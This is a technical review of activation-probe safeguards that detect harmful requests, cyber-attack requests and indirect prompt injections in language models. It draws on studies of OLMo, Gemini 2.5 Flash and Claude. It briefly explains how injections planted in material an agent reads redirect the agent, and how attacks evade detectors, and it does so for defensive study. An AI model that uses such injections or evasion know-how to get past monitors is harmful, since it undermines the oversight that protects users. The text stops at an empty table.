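A newly initialised model has random weights and has learned nothing about harm, so any separation between harmful and benign prompts in its hidden states must come from the input. Maruyama and Pace used this fact in an exploratory report on OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. For 39 of these checkpoints, Maruyama and Pace computed difference-of-means directions for seven harm categories from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, using 1,000 prompts per category and an equal number of Alpaca instructions.

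The AUROC on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was very high even near initialisation, because the direction in effect counts words. An untrained model assigns each token a fixed random vector, and random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another. If "cocaine" occurs only in the harmful prompts, its vector is part of the difference of means, and new prompts containing the word score higher.

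Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. At the early checkpoints, the AUROC for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum. An untrained model can't recognise either category by its meaning, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained other clues.

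Two further tests used Wang and colleagues' datasets. When the harmless examples were cleaned requests, the AUROC was near chance at initialisation and rose during training. When the harmless examples had also been paraphrased, the AUROC was again high early on, because the harmful and harmless examples again differed in sentence structure. The first result is the best evidence here that a trained model adds something to the harm direction. It also suggests that Wang and colleagues' probes may have scored cleaned requests lower than harmful ones, even though they flagged both.

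In the same checkpoints, the direction for privacy was furthest from the rest, while those for violence, drugs and financial crime lay close together. Part of this pattern was already visible at initialisation, so similar vocabulary can make two categories' directions look alike. This may also have contributed to the near-identical directions that Shah and colleagues found.

An untrained checkpoint is an easy control for anyone who has access to one. If a direction computed from random weights already has an AUROC of 0.9 on a test set, a trained model's 0.98 on the same set is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

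### Moving a probe to a successor model

Developers regularly replace models with newer versions, and refitting a probe each time means collecting hidden states from the new model. Tsatsos tested whether refitting is necessary by fitting probes on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

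For each model, he also computed the difference of means between XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. The table gives the base probe's AUROC on XSTest.

| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled model | Rotation | On the instruction-tuned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
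| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The AUROC barely changed, and it rose in five of the eight cases. On OR-Bench the changes were also small, from −0.015 to +0.053. Rotations of this size seem to be normal for distillation, because 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

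A 35° rotation should lower the old probe's AUROC only modestly. If both classes are round clouds of equal spread, the distance between their means along the old probe's direction is multiplied by the cosine of the angle, as in the earlier example of two directions 73° apart. For the distilled Llama model, a newly fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to class means 2.09 standard deviations apart. Multiplying by cos 35.1° = 0.82 gives 1.71 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.887. The old probe's actual AUROC was 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe separated the classes somewhat better than the angle predicts, which can happen if part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect its scores.

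The result covers only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 bases and one distillation recipe. Probes do not transfer this well to every successor model. Llorente-Saguer measured a 73° rotation in Gemma-3, and TPR collapsed with it.

### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold does not

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a new model or dataset adds the same amount to every score or multiplies every score by the same positive number. But these changes can alter the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold. For example, in a probe with score w·h + b, moving every hidden state by a vector δ moves every score by w·δ, which can push some requests across the threshold.

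The earlier worked example, with its threshold of 2.33 for a 1% FPR, shows how much this can matter if both classes move together:

| Shift of all scores | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 37% | 1% |
| Up by 1 | 0.921 | 75% | 9% |
| Down by 1 | 0.921 | 9% | 0.04% |

The detector raises nine times as many false alarms after the upward shift and misses nine in ten harmful requests after the downward shift.

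Tsatsos observed something like the upward shift. At the default threshold, a logistic regression probability of one half, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models, although the AUROC had hardly changed.

The threshold failed in the other direction when applied to a different dataset. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting probably explains some of this gap. The default threshold caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so the 90% threshold must have been much stricter. For that to happen, nearly all of XSTest's unsafe prompts must have scored far above the default, as one would expect if Tsatsos scored the same 450 prompts on which he had fitted the probe. A threshold set on held-out XSTest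 prompts would presumably have been lower and caught more of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

An operator can correct a uniform shift in scores by recalibrating on a few hundred harmless requests, but this doesn't fix the overlap between classes on OR-Bench. If the scores there followed bell curves of equal width, the base models' AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 would mean a TPR of only about 4% to 18% at a threshold that let through 99% of the alarming-sounding harmless prompts.

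### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusals

A deployed model already refuses some requests, which is a form of harm detection. A probe is useful as a safeguard only if it catches harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, without raising many more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues compared refusals with 38 activation-based detectors across 15 open models from four developers.

The test set has 1,712 harmful requests from existing benchmarks, in forms such as slang, misspellings, legitimate-sounding justifications and jailbreaks. It also has 536 harmless requests, including some wrapped in the same jailbreaks and everyday instructions with one or two violent words, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." The median model refused about 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

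Since refusal has no adjustable threshold, the researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then compared the shares of harmful requests that the probes and the model caught. Latent Guard in the table is a detector by Zhao and colleagues that measures how much closer a hidden state is, by cosine, to the harmful average than to the harmless one, and averages this difference over all layers.

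| Detector | Harmful requests caught, median over 15 models |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the instruction | 23% |
| Linear probe, last token of the instruction, 2,000 examples per class | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier, same examples | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, same examples | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the chat template | 43.9% |

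The best-known of these detectors does worse than the model's refusals when it reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and a probe with 20 times as much training data only matches them there. When Latent Guard reads the hidden state at the end of the chat template, it does better than refusal in 12 of the 15 models and equally well in the other three. The median gain is 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference between the two medians in the table because each median comes from a different model.

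Mishra and colleagues argue that the better detector is mainly a copy of the model's decision to refuse. Their test uses requests that one model refuses and another answers. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's harm score is higher for a request that A refused and B answered than for one that A answered and B refused, and let π_BA be the same with the models swapped. They then compute

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

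If both models' scores reflected only the request, they would rank these requests identically. A ranking that agreed with A's refusals 70% of the time would agree with B's 30% of the time, and Π would be 0. If each model's scores instead agreed with its own refusals 70% of the time, Π would be 0.4. On a separate set of 1,048 requests, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. The model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal had a Π of 0.45.

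Of the 38 detectors, those with a Π of at least 0.25 on the reworded requests caught 4 to 10 points more than refusal did. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more, and no detector had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. Llorente-Saguer's best TPR also came from the last template token, so the same explanation may apply there.

A probe that imitates a model's refusals can detect harmful requests better than the refusals do, because a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, while the probe also registers requests the model nearly refused. The labels exaggerate this advantage. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a listed phrase, and an audit of 135 harmful requests labeled as answered found harmful help in only 13 of the replies. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals that used other wording. Flagging these requests raises the probe's score, although the model's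 replies did little harm.

Such a probe can't catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer. Gemma 3 12B explained how to fabricate invoices to a user who claimed to be preventing fraud, and the probes coupled to the model's decision also failed to flag the request.

Probes improved detection in two cases. The first was persuasion, where a harmful request comes with a legitimate-sounding justification. Models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while some probes at the end of the instruction detected as many as 26%. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class also ranked these requests better than the sentence-embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 in AUROC.

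The second was alarming words in harmless instructions. When the researchers set the threshold on those instructions alone, the probes with 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. Sentence embeddings gained only 3 points from the same examples. But the false alarms moved to harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping. The linear probe flagged 59% of these at that threshold, compared with 4% for refusal.

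The comparison omits detectors that pool over all tokens, such as those of Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz, and each threshold depends on only about 24 flagged harmless requests. Counting every reworded refusal as a refusal would raise the models' own detection rate and make the probes look worse by comparison.

### Training on matched negatives

If a probe learns whatever separates its harmful training examples from its harmless ones, better harmless examples should improve it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on a related task, detecting indirect prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The probe has to flag material that contains a planted instruction, rather than harmful requests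 from the user.

The usual training data contrasts moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same conversations. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier can pass the usual test without using the model. They gave it seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the text the agent had just read, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

They then added two kinds of matched negatives. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection, so position is useless as a clue. A look-alike is a harmless notice in the attacker's typical formatting, so formatting is useless as a clue too. They also added attacks in plain text, so that the probe would not need formatting to recognise an attack. In the table, only the training data changes, while the classifier and its default threshold stay the same. The figures are medians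 over six open models.

| Share flagged | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

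In familiar applications, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%, depending on the model, and the probe still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks. Each addition reduced false alarms on its own kind of example. The probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes when only clean twins were added, and 37% of clean twins when only look-alikes were added. Any single set of matched examples therefore calls for caution, because the probe may switch to the next available clue. The probe also still flagged 49% of look-alikes in two other attack formats, which had appeared in the training data only in real attacks.

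In new applications the probe still raised few false alarms, but it also gave many attacks low scores and missed 42% of the plain-text ones. It still ranked these attacks against their clean twins better than the standard probe did, so the misses were partly due to the default threshold.

The extra data mattered less for detection with a strict threshold, which lies above most clean twins anyway. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. With standard data, the probe then flagged 91% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, compared with 95% with matched data.

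The same data also reduced a word-count filter's false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. In new applications, that filter stopped 87% of the successful attacks with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, but only 38% with the threshold from the training applications. The probe stopped fewer attacks than the filter with the local threshold (74%) but more with the training threshold (82%), so its threshold carried over better here.

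### Contrastive pairs and rules

Google's *AASE* (2026) applies a similar idea to harmful content, prompt injection and company policies. It trains its probes on contrasting pairs to separate the safety signal from topic and style. With Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC was 1.00 and the class means were 7.2 standard deviations apart. For prompt injection, the AUROC was at least 0.88 in all seven models tested, and for three company policies it ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

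*AASE* reports a TPR of 88% against 50% for Llama Guard 3, and 33 milliseconds per check against 306, but it gives no FPR for either, so the detection rates are hard to compare. The 88% also fits poorly with the reported separation of 7.2 standard deviations, which would allow almost perfect detection at an FPR far below 0.1% if the scores were normally distributed. The 88% presumably comes from a harder test or a weaker model. Without an FPR on harmless requests about the same topics, we can't tell from these numbers whether contrastive training solves the problem that the matched pairs exposed.

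*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network on the attention outputs of several layers to detect 23 simple elements, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something. Logical rules then combine these elements to identify each type of misuse, instead of a separate direction for each type. The rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so neither a harmless question about tax nor a threat in a crime story triggers it alone.

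Requiring two elements can sharply reduce false alarms. If each detector wrongly fires in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the other, both do so in 0.25%. Requiring both also lowers the detection rate, because two detectors that each catch 95% of cases both fire in about 90%. Real elements are seldom independent. For example, a customer-service chat is likely to involve both personal information and payment.

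Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system with Mistral 7B on nine types of misuse, using misuse conversations and, for each type, 500 harmless conversations about closely related subjects. The system's average AUROC was 0.99, and its average FPR rounded to zero, with a maximum of 2%. Its balanced accuracy of 0.96 implies that the rules caught about 92% of the misuse. An activation classifier trained directly on each type of misuse had an AUROC of 0.97 and an average FPR of 7%, rising to 35% for phishing.

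These are the best same-topic results of any detector here, but GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples used to train the element detectors and the test conversations. The rules also depend on what the harmless set contains. The election propaganda rule requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it would also match a neutral summary of the candidates' positions.

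The false alarm rate varied more on conversations from outside the study. The system flagged 0.8% of the dialogues in DialogueSum but 8.8% of those in UltraChat, a collection of general chats with an assistant. This may be because a rule is met when its elements appear anywhere in the conversation. A long, varied chat can satisfy the phishing rule if it contains a piece of writing near the beginning and a request for personal details near the end.

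## Probes on production models: Gemini and Claude

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic each published work on activation probes built for models with real users. These probes have to handle inputs of very different lengths while raising very few false alarms. Kramár and colleagues at Google tried to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks Claude's replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

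### Cyber-attack requests and their harmless neighbours

Requests for help with cyber-attacks are hard to detect because many legitimate requests resemble them. Defenders ask how an attack works so that they can stop it, and ordinary programming questions use some of the same vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect and label harmless requests of this kind. Examples include requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training platforms.

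The probes' training set had only 3,175 examples. It included no long inputs because training on them takes a lot of compute. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a deployed probe must also work on inputs far longer than any in its training set.

### Why probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the text was code from public repositories, and the request came before, after or between them. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones.

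Averaging the probe's scores across all tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 200 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores 0, and the threshold is 1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about 0.002 and the probe misses it.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. With a single set of weights, its score is

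f = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network has processed it. The learned vector q determines the token's weight, and the learned vector v determines its score. The probe can learn to give most of the weight to suspicious tokens, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. If each of the 200 harmful tokens has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one, together they have 94% of the weight in a 2,000-token prompt but only 3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

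Scoring a prompt by its highest token score avoids dilution but causes false alarms. A probe trained with attention and then run with the maximum caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token that scores above the threshold. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

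The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

f = max over t of (Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ), summing over j = t − 9, …, t

Here aⱼ is the token's attention weight and vⱼ is its score. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful window's score, and a single high-scoring token is averaged with its neighbours. The full probe adds up ten such weighted averages, each with its own q and v.

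The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test data | Linear, mean | Attention | Attention, maximum | Attention, best window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
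| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Share of attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The window probe misses only 3% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But it flags harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and Flash flags them even more often, so running a full language model doesn't solve the problem of hard benign prompts. The figures for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 conversations and makes these figures imprecise. Seven false alarms in 61 are consistent with a true FPR from about 6% to 22%.

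Some of the failures on long inputs may occur because each probe uses the same threshold for every input length. The attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks with few false positives. Measuring how much this would help requires error rates at more than one threshold.

Using long prompts to train the attention probe also reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe that combines maximum and minimum values over the tokens and was about as accurate overall as the window probe.

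The window mainly helps with the change in length. On public datasets with similar training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did at least as well as the windowed one.

### Choosing the threshold and the error metric

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold τ by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The researchers wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary requests, but would accept occasional false alarms on security questions.

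According to their overview of the datasets, the validation data contained only short ordinary requests and short attacks. The threshold therefore minimises 50 · FPR + 5 · (1 − TPR), and the weight for security questions has no effect. The ROC curve has a slope of 10 at the best threshold, as in the earlier worked example where one request in 10,000 was harmful and a miss was as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

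The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but found that the probes missed too many. With that weight, the window probe flagged only 0.2% of short coding requests and 2% of short security questions, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of those spread over several turns.

The paper's main results don't support its occasional claim that its probes outperform the language models. The weighted test error was 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.64% for the window probe. These totals match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe. With the paper's lower weight for misses, the probe had the lowest error, at 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. Which detector is better therefore depends on how one weighs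 misses against false alarms, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

The totals include two more sets of attacks altered to avoid detection, but error rates on a fixed set don't measure how well a detector withstands people who adapt their attacks to it.

### Scoring every token of Claude's reply

Anthropic's probe monitors the reply while Claude is writing it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. After each token t, it computes

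pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

The vector ψₜ joins the token's hidden states from every layer into one list. Probes that used fewer layers were less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

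A reply can have thousands of tokens, and a single misleading score could stop it. The researchers therefore smooth the scores. During training, they average zₜ over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number:

mₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · mₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest token. Suppose α = 0.25, the threshold is 1, and every token so far has scored −2, so the average is also −2. If the next token scores 4, the average rises only to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.5. Without smoothing, that token would have triggered a flag. If the token after it scores −2, the average falls to −0.875. If the tokens keep scoring 4 instead, the average rises to 0.63 and then 1.47, so the probe flags the reply at the third token that scores 4.

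A smaller α suppresses isolated spikes more but delays detection. Kramár and colleagues tried the same smoothing on a linear probe for Gemini, with α = 0.5 and the highest average as the final score. The probe missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless conversations about security. With α = 0.5, half of every spike passes into the average, which may partly explain the false alarms.

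### A training loss that punishes one confident mistake

The labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge each position. A harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each position according to the smoothed score z̄ₜ:

loss = Σₜ ωₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/T) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/T)

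Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. The constant T controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

Consider an exchange with 100 scored positions, where 99 have a score of −3 and one has a score of 4:

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
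|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.09 | 3.69 |
| Harmful | 3.02 | 0.27 |

If the exchange is harmless, the single high score is a false alarm that would have stopped the reply. The ordinary average gives this mistake little weight, while the weighted loss penalises it heavily. If the exchange is harmful, one high score is enough to detect it, and the weighted loss barely penalises the low scores elsewhere.

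Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and combining them worked best. The researchers then set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to obtain weapons information, roughly 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did, even though both refused the same share of general chats.

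### How the probe feeds a larger classifier

In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and a threshold at zero would let the reply continue. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining the probe and the classifier means one can correct some of the other's mistakes.

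Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without applying them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

The refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as false alarms, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so the overall FPR can't be much above 0.05%. The paper contrasts this figure with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind. In the paper's later comparison, a two-stage system without a probe had an even lower refusal rate of 0.036%. The measurements come from different periods, so the small difference may not mean much, but they provide no evidence that adding the probe reduced false alarms.

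The clearest gain is in compute. The system without a probe checked all traffic with a smaller language model, which used about a third as much compute as the main classifier, and sent roughly 10% of the traffic on to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, that system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe takes almost no compute, so using one and sending 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier takes about 0.055, or one eighth as much. This agrees with the reported eightfold saving. Compared with an earlier classifier that read every exchange in full, the saving is about fortyfold.

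### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless traffic and the classifier clears 99% of those flags. The final FPR is then

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 = 0.05%

Anthropic's figures are close to this. Its system escalates 5.5% of all queries and refuses 0.05%, so it clears about 99% of the escalated ones. The 1% in the calculation has to be the classifier's error rate on the harmless requests that the probe escalates. The classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic would usually be too low, because the probe tends to escalate the requests that look most suspicious.

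If the system refuses only when both stages flag a request, and their errors are independent, the true-positive rates also multiply, as with GAVEL's paired elements. A probe that catches 95% of harmful requests and a classifier that catches 90% would both flag 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of them. If the classifier misses every request that the probe misses, the combined TPR rises to 90%, because the probe adds no misses to the classifier's 10%. If they never miss the same request, it falls to 85%. Anthropic's system doesn't follow this formula exactly, because a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score.

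A loose threshold makes sense for the probe because a false flag at that stage only triggers a second check. A miss is more serious, since the request never reaches the classifier. If the probe were used alone to block requests, the same threshold would refuse one harmless request in 20, and because harmful requests are so rare in real traffic, nearly all refusals would be mistakes.

In the worked example with two bell curves, the detector on its own needs a threshold of 3.29 for an FPR of 0.05%, and catches only 10% of harmful requests. As a first stage that may flag 5% of harmless requests, it can use a threshold of 1.645 and catches 64% of harmful ones. If the second stage confirms 90% of those harmful requests and clears 99% of the false flags, the combined system catches 57% at the same FPR of 0.05%.

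The second stage helps much less when it tends to misclassify the same requests as the first. In the Gemini study, Flash flagged 14% of the short harmless security questions. If a probe sent all such questions to Flash, their final FPR would still be 14%, regardless of the average FPR over all traffic.

Kramár and colleagues use a different two-stage rule for Gemini. The probe accepts requests with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and Flash classifies the rest. To choose the two cut-offs, they start by sending every request to Flash. They then move the cut-offs inward step by step so that the probe classifies more requests, each time choosing the step that adds the least error per Flash call saved. The resulting system used Flash for fewer than 10% of requests and cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was also lower, although the uncertainty ranges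 overlap.

The second check doesn't have to be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear score and add more complex terms only for uncertain cases:

s(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + …

Here z is the average hidden state. The squared terms respond to combinations of its coordinates, which a linear score can't do. If the linear part gives a probability close to 0 or 1, the calculation stops there. In tests on four open models, this shortcut performed about as well as computing every term and used only slightly more compute on average than a linear probe. Because the method averages over tokens, it would probably have the same problem with very long inputs as the linear probe for Gemini.

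### Later deployments

In February 2026, Anthropic extended its use of probes to detect cyber-attacks with Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News reports that the company developed six probes, which read the model's activations while it writes a reply. According to Fortune (2026), they flag potential misuse in real time. Anthropic also considered blocking traffic automatically, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that this "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

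In April, Anthropic used probes on Claude Mythos Preview to monitor three categories of cyber activity, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the developer's safety report). The probes did not block exchanges, because only vetted partners had access to the model. Without blocking, a false alarm doesn't interrupt a legitimate user's work.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had a two-stage system like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a probe screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Anthropic now allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a routine part of secure development, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs. Vetted security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted. These changes can reduce the number of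 legitimate users who are refused, even if the detector is no more accurate. The vetting also provides the kind of verifiable evidence that Schwarz recommends.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's classifiers still block some benign requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyber tasks. The safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The card's comparison doesn't specify whether the change came from the probes, the classifiers or the thresholds.

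## Reporting false-positive rates by category

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all of Claude's traffic. It would barely change if the system refused most requests from a small group, such as people who test computer networks for a living. Suppose a test set contains 9,000 everyday requests and 1,000 legitimate security requests, and a detector flags 9 of the everyday requests (0.1%) and 400 of the security requests (40%). The pooled false-positive rate is 409 in 10,000, or 4.1%. This describes neither group, since it is about 40 times the rate for everyday requests and about a tenth of the rate for security requests.

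### Pooled, mean and worst-category rates

Let n_c be the number of harmless requests in category c, FPR_c the share of them that the detector flags, and C the number of categories. Then

pooled rate = Σ n_c · FPR_c / Σ n_c

mean rate = (1/C) · Σ FPR_c

worst-category rate = the highest FPR_c

In the example, these are 4.1%, 20% and 40%.

The pooled rate estimates the share of harmless requests the detector would flag if users sent each category as often as it appears in the test set. Real proportions usually differ, because whoever builds the test set chooses its proportions. If security requests made up 1% of harmless traffic instead of 10%, the detector would flag 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.5% of that traffic. An operator who knows the real proportions should use them to weight the category rates.

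The mean rate tells us how the detector does on a typical category, however rare that category is. But it depends on where someone draws the lines between categories, as XSTest shows. Its 250 safe questions fall into ten types of 25:

- homonyms
- figurative language
- safe targets
- safe contexts
- definitions
- historical events
- nonsense discrimination against a real group
- real discrimination against a nonsense group
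- privacy of public figures
- privacy of fictional characters

Tsatsos merges the two discrimination types into one group and the two privacy types into another, because each pair shares one set of unsafe counterparts. He averages his results over the resulting eight groups. A detector that flags half of the privacy questions and nothing else would have a mean FPR of 10% over the ten types but 6.25% over the eight groups.

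The worst-category rate is 50% in both cases. This rate matters most to people whose work falls mainly in that category, because an average over other people's requests is a poor guide to how often the detector will flag theirs. The breakdown can also help explain the errors. False alarms on homonyms suggest the detector reacts to single words, while false alarms on definitions or historical events suggest it reacts to topics.

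Even a strict limit on the pooled FPR can hide a difference between categories. A 1% limit allows seven false alarms in Llorente-Saguer's test set. If all seven were XSTest questions, the FPR would be 2.8% on XSTest and zero on Alpaca.

### Exact intervals for small categories

Splitting a test set into categories leaves fewer prompts in each, so chance affects each rate more. If the prompts are independent, the number flagged follows a binomial distribution, which the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses directly. When k of n prompts are flagged, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true FPR at which k or more flags would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the true FPR at which k or fewer would.

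With no flags at all, the upper end p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If a detector flags no prompts, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its FPR is 1.5% for 250 prompts and 13.7% for 25. A detector that flags none of XSTest's 250 safe questions therefore has a fairly low FPR on XSTest as a whole, but its true FPR on any single type, with 25 questions, could still be more than one in eight. If the detector flags every prompt in a category of n prompts, the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/n), which is 59% for seven prompts.

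The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. If someone reports intervals for ten independent categories, the chance that at least one misses its true rate can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of categories. With ten categories, each interval must have a 99.5% confidence level, which makes it wider.

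| Flags | Observed FPR | 95% interval for one category | 99.5% interval, for ten categories together |
|---|---|---|---|
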